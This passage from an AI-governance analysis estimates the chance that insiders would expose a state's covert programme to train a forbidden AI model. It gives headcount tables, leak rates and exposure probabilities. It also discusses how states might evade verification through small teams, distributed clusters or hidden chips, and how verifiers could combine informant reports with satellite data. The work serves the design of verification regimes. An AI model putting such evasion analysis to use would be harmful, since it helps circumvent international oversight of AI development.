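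The effect of punishment is difficult to separate from everything else. By Herbig's count, about two Americans a year began spying from 1947 to 1979, more than seven a year in the 1980s and fewer than three a year after that. A country's leak rate can evidently triple within a decade. Espionage carried long prison sentences throughout the Cold War, so the threat of prison can't explain the sharp rise in the 1980s. Herbig points to an influx of young servicemen, many of whom failed as spies.

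Of the known American spies who began after 1990, surveillance stopped a quarter before they could pass anything on. The true share is probably smaller, because the data include every spy caught early but may miss some who succeeded. Surveillance may also discourage people from trying, which arrest records can't show.

Hostile recruitment could raise p most in small teams. Of the offenders who began after 1990, 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. A foreign service can't approach four million clearance holders one by one, but it could study every member of a team of 40 whose names are on published papers. Halving the team might therefore raise the risk per person, in which case the total risk would fall by less than half.

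Families also add to the risk. Of the 62 offenders who had no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. One of the 21, Gwendolyn Myers, transcribed the notes that her husband brought home.

### Open and closed societies

Most of these rates come from the United States and Britain, where newspapers can print a leak and an employee can usually travel abroad. The public-exposure rates are unlikely to hold in a country that censors its press. Soviet citizens learned about Biopreparat only when their government admitted it, although some Biopreparat staff had by then known the truth for nearly two decades.

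Foreign discovery may differ less between closed and open societies. Biopreparat had harsh secrecy laws, secret police and staff who could rarely meet foreigners, yet its estimated rate of 6 × 10^−5 to 3 × 10^−4 overlaps with those from open societies. This estimate rests on only one defector from one programme, which is well known partly because he defected. But it suggests that a closed state can't assume its p is close to zero.

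A closed state has some advantages in preventing leaks because it can forbid staff to travel, watch their messages and threaten their relatives. But it may also create informants it would not otherwise have had. Half of the whistleblowers in the case studies first reported the problem inside their own organisation, and some people will go no further if somebody listens. An employee who believes an internal complaint would send her to prison can only stay silent or go to a foreign government, though most would presumably stay silent.

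For a closed state, a central p of about 10^−4 seems reasonable. This is a third of the value for open societies and lies within the range for Biopreparat. It represents almost entirely the risk of foreign discovery. At this rate, the 2,000-person effort in the opening example would have a 45% chance of exposure within three years.

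## Estimates for three sizes of covert programme

Combining the earlier estimates for builders, operating staff and researchers gives about 160 to 280 people who would know that a government was training a forbidden model, depending on the size of the programme. The government probably wouldn't have to tell 2,000 people.

### Headcount and knowledge by group

The tables use round numbers near the middle of the earlier ranges. Numbers marked (s) come from published staff lists, those marked (d) are calculated from figures for other sites, and those marked (a) are assumptions. Each table describes a hidden site with a normal-sized research team.

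**10,000 H100-equivalents**

| Group | Headcount | Partly informed | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and buyers | 5 (a) | 0 (a) | 5 (a) |
| Builders | 200 (d) | 20 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Suppliers and officials | 80 (a) | 25 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Operating staff | 50 (d) | 15 (a) | 5 (a) |
| Researchers | 200 (s) | 50 (a) | 150 (a) |
| Total (d) | 535 | 110 | 160 |
| Range of the total (d) | 310 to 940 | 30 to 260 | 80 to 320 |

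**100,000 H100-equivalents**

| Group | Headcount | Partly informed | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and buyers | 10 (a) | 0 (a) | 10 (a) |
| Builders | 2,000 (d) | 200 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Suppliers and officials | 300 (a) | 100 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Operating staff | 200 (d) | 60 (a) | 20 (a) |
| Researchers | 200 (s) | 50 (a) | 150 (a) |
| Total (d) | 2,710 | 410 | 180 |
| Range of the total (d) | 1,300 to 4,100 | 160 to 700 | 90 to 350 |

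**1,000,000 H100-equivalents**

| Group | Headcount | Partly informed | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and buyers | 30 (a) | 0 (a) | 30 (a) |
| Builders | 13,000 (d) | 1,300 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Suppliers and officials | 1,200 (a) | 400 (a) | 0 (a) |
| Operating staff | 900 (d) | 300 (a) | 100 (a) |
| Researchers | 200 (s) | 50 (a) | 150 (a) |
| Total (d) | 15,330 | 2,050 | 280 |
| Range of the total (d) | 9,100 to 24,000 | 1,100 to 3,300 | 140 to 500 |

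The split between partly informed and witting people is the weakest part of these tables. One builder in ten works on the racks, the network or commissioning, as before. About a third of the suppliers and officials know that the order includes AI chips. Among the operating staff whose jobs reveal the most, a quarter know that the site is undeclared. Three quarters of the researchers also know this, while the rest believe the authorities have declared it. For the ranges, the researchers' share varies from half to all.

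The largest programme employs almost 30 times as many people as the smallest, but less than twice as many know the secret, because the research team stays the same size while the building site grows. Researchers make up 94% of those who know in the smallest programme and just over half in the largest. A verifier who judged the risk of a leak by the number of employees would greatly overestimate how much that risk differs between a small site and a large one.

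The tables leave out the political leaders who approve the programme, the security officers who watch its staff, and people who turn down a job. Scher suggests that a verifier could run sting operations, posing as a covert project to catch researchers willing to join one. If researchers knew about the stings, some might report a genuine offer in case it was a test.

### The chance of exposure over four years

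Suppose the state takes two years to build the site and then trains models there for two years. The planners and buyers know the secret for all four years. The research team grows steadily during construction, so each witting research post adds three person-years on average. The operating staff arrive when the site opens, so each witting post adds two person-years.

| H100-equivalents | Planners and buyers | Operating staff | Researchers | Total person-years |
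|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 450 | 480 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 450 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 120 | 200 | 450 | 770 |

All these entries are derived from the tables above and the assumed schedule. They leave out former staff, who seem much less likely than current staff to become spies.

The earlier evidence suggested a central leak rate of 3 × 10^−4 per person-year in an open society and 10^−4 in a closed one, where almost all the risk is foreign discovery. If foreign discovery is about equally likely in both, the open society's rate is 10^−4 for foreign discovery plus 2 × 10^−4 for public exposure. The calculations below split the low (10^−5) and high (10^−3) total rates in the same proportion. The split is only a rough assumption, since nearly all the leaks from Los Alamos went to a foreign government.

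For the programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the middle rates give:

- public exposure: 530 × 2 × 10^−4 = 0.106, and 1 − e^(−0.106) = 10%
- foreign discovery: 530 × 10^−4 = 0.053, and 1 − e^(−0.053) = 5%
- either: 0.106 + 0.053 = 0.159, and 1 − e^(−0.159) = 15%

With the low rates, the exponents are 0.0035 and 0.0018, so the chance of either kind of exposure is 0.5%. With the high rates, they are 0.353 and 0.177, which gives 41%. The next table shows the same calculation for all three programmes, with the results for the low, middle and high rates in each cell.

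| H100-equivalents | Public exposure | Foreign discovery | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3%, 9%, 27% | 0.2%, 5%, 15% | 0.5%, 13%, 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.4%, 10%, 30% | 0.2%, 5%, 16% | 0.5%, 15%, 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5%, 14%, 40% | 0.3%, 7%, 23% | 0.8%, 21%, 54% |

For a closed society, nearly all the risk is in the foreign-discovery column. At the middle rates, a covert programme would probably run for four years without an insider exposing it, even in an open society.

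Partly informed people add little to the chance of exposure. In the middle programme, their knowledge lasts about 970 person-years in total, including the time after the builders leave. At an exposure rate of 3 × 10^−6 per person-year, typical for whole workforces, they raise the chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the largest programme, they raise it by about one point. They would matter more if inspectors could question them.

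### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the middle programme, which has a 15% chance of exposure at the central rate for an open society.

| Input | Lower value | Chance | Higher value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 10^−5 | 0.5% | 10^−3 | 41% |
| Years of training | 1 | 10% | 8 | 38% |
| Research team | 40, all witting | 6% | 300, three quarters witting | 20% |
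| Share of researchers who are witting | half | 11% | all | 18% |
| Builders | 1,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 15% |

The leak rate is the input that matters most and has the poorest evidence. Better data on staffing would narrow the ranges in the earlier tables but would hardly change what a verifier should expect to hear from insiders.

A small team would take longer to do the work, which limits how much a government can gain from using one. If a team of 40 needed six years to train the model instead of two, the chance of exposure would be 13%, almost as high as for the normal team.

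Recruitment could matter as much as the size of the team. Suppose 100 researchers turn down a job after guessing what it is, and on average have three years in which they could report it. If they are as likely to talk as the staff, the chance of exposure rises from 15% to 22%. They may be more likely to talk, since they would lose nothing if the programme collapsed.

A verifier may be able to change the leak rate among the people a cheating state employs, though it can't choose how many there are. If large rewards tripled that rate, as the American fraud data suggested they might, the chance of exposure would rise to 38%, the same as if the training phase lasted eight years instead of two.

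### Published estimates of covert AI projects

Some published judgements consider it much more likely that a covert project would be discovered. They mostly concern larger projects and depend more on tracking chips and finding buildings than on insiders.

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Plan A* scenario describes an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, explains that the two countries would look for existing chips first in data centres, since most are in ones too large and power-hungry to hide, and would use the sellers' customer records to help find the rest. The AI Futures Project expects this to locate 98.5% of all chips, and calculates that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that could rapidly improve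 itself and give the state a decisive advantage.

Their supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the agreement. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. One of its authors has said that a project with about 500,000 would very likely be detected, but is less sure of this. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029. Diverting 1.5 million would take less than 1% of that, but about 7% of the roughly 20 million in the estimates used here.

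Locating 98.5% of chips would take much better records than the public has now. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, although it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's supply, twice the share that *Plan A* expects to remain hidden worldwide. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, so more than half may have left no public trace. However, many smuggled chips could be in ordinary commercial data centres rather than secret buildings, and a government could declare those data centres once an agreement began.

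Another reason the largest reference programme would be hard to hide in China is that it would use much of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). A programme with a million would take more than a third of that, and the companies that lost access to the chips would notice. The smallest programme would take less than half a per cent.

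*How to Catch a GPU* also estimates how small a site must be for satellites to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket. In one test, software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The sample was small, and nobody was trying to hide the sites.

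A state might also try to spread its training over many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) judges it "highly unlikely" that such an operation would stay secret. MIRI, the research institute behind the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, proposes limiting the total memory of an unregistered cluster as well as its speed. It calculates that this would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many clusters. It expects such an operation to be discovered partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and some of them might report what they saw.

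The strength of that argument depends on what the technicians understand. Suppose there are 20,000 sites and each technician looks after 20 of them for two years, which makes 1,000 technicians and 2,000 person-years. If they all know the purpose, the chance of exposure is 45% at the central rate. If they see only a few servers in a back room, it is less than 1% at the whole-workforce rate. MIRI also relies on chip tracking and inspections, which would matter more in the second case.

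| Source | Size of the project | Judgement | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A* supplement | median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents | China could divert this many, before later detection | chip accounting |
| An author of *Plan A* | about 500,000 | detection very likely, but less than certain | not given in detail |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | 100,000 | difficult to hide, but can't be ruled out | satellite images, power use and chip accounting |
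| MIRI | tens of thousands of small clusters | highly unlikely to stay secret | chip accounting, technicians and inspections |

None of these sources calculates how often insiders would talk. At full strength, the middle reference programme has 180 witting people, which at the central rate gives about a 5% chance of exposure a year. If satellites, electricity records or chip accounting have more than a 5% chance of finding a site each year, they are more likely than its staff to expose it. That seems likely for a site drawing 140 megawatts, unless the state hides it well. Insiders matter relatively more at 14 megawatts, where the physical signs are weaker but almost as many people know the secret.

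### From a leak to detection

A leak helps the verifier only if it reaches the verifier, is convincing and comes early enough to act on. The leak rates already allow for some of these failures, since they come mostly from cases in which somebody listened. But a newspaper or a foreign government may learn of the programme without an inspector ever visiting the site.

Public exposure will almost always reach the verifier, but a rival government may keep what it discovers to itself. An employee who wants to tell the verifier directly needs a safe way to do it, which is hard to provide when only a few dozen people could have known what she reported. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how a reporting system could let each person plausibly deny having reported anything while still helping to decide whom to audit. Random inspections could also provide deniability,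 because a visit would not prove that somebody had talked.

The verifier must then decide whether to believe the report. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The article criticises a proposal for rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, under which a false alarm could start a conflict. If the first response is an inspection, a mistake does far less harm, so the verifier can act on weaker evidence.

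AI may increase a verifier's need for human sources while making them harder to recruit and check. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will produce a flood of disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. But a state could use AI to invent informants, and the article notes that counter-intelligence services might use it to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

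The accused state can refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, or presume that the state is hiding something. The verifier would then need only enough evidence to demand a visit, without having to prove what was in the building.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. In the middle programme, the witting staff have accumulated only about 220 of the 530 person-years by the end of the first 100-day training run, and the chance of a leak by then is 6% at the central rate. If the verifier needs six months to check a report and arrange a visit, the leak has to come six months earlier, and the chance falls to 4%. Six months may be optimistic, since British and American inspectors reached Biopreparat's sites more than a year after Pasechnik defected.

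How early a verifier must detect a covert programme depends on what it wants to prevent. AI Frontiers warns that a breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to notice and respond, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model as progress that surprised senior American officials. *Plan A* expects a covert project to need more than ten years to become decisive. Over two years of building and eight of training, the largest reference programme would have a 52% chance of exposure in an open society and a 22% chance in a closed one. Insiders would therefore have a reasonable chance of preventing the worst outcome, but little chance of preventing the first forbidden model.

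### Combining a technical clue with a human report

A report too weak to act on by itself can become convincing when it agrees with a technical clue. Suppose one of 10,000 similar buildings contains a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that about 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If the hidden site has a 90% chance of having one, a satellite search for cooling towers would flag about 300 other buildings and probably the hidden site. Each flagged building would have only about a 0.3% chance of being the hidden site.

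Now suppose somebody reports AI chips in one of the buildings. If a hidden site has a 10% chance of producing such a report, and an ordinary building has a one in 10,000 chance, through mistake or malice, the report alone raises the chance that the building is the hidden site to about 9%.

If the same building also has a cooling tower, the two likelihood ratios multiply. A cooling tower is 30 times as likely at a hidden site as at an ordinary building, and a report is 1,000 times as likely. Together they turn odds of about 1 to 10,000 into 3 to 1, a 75% chance. A treaty council might reject an inspection demand based on the tower alone (0.3%) or the report alone (9%), but rejecting one based on a 75% chance would be much harder.

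The multiplication works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A neighbour's report of a data centre, based on seeing its cooling tower, adds almost nothing to the satellite image, while a technician's description of the servers adds much more because satellite images don't show the inside of the building. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes this limit and that smaller data centres in existing buildings may have no clear outward signs.

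Each kind of evidence can also help the verifier look for the other. Once an informant names a site, analysts can check old images to see when the cooling equipment and substation appeared. FAS used a series of images this way to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If the physical evidence comes first, inspectors know which electricians and technicians to interview. The verifier can also cite the satellite image when it asks for a visit, without revealing that there was an informant.
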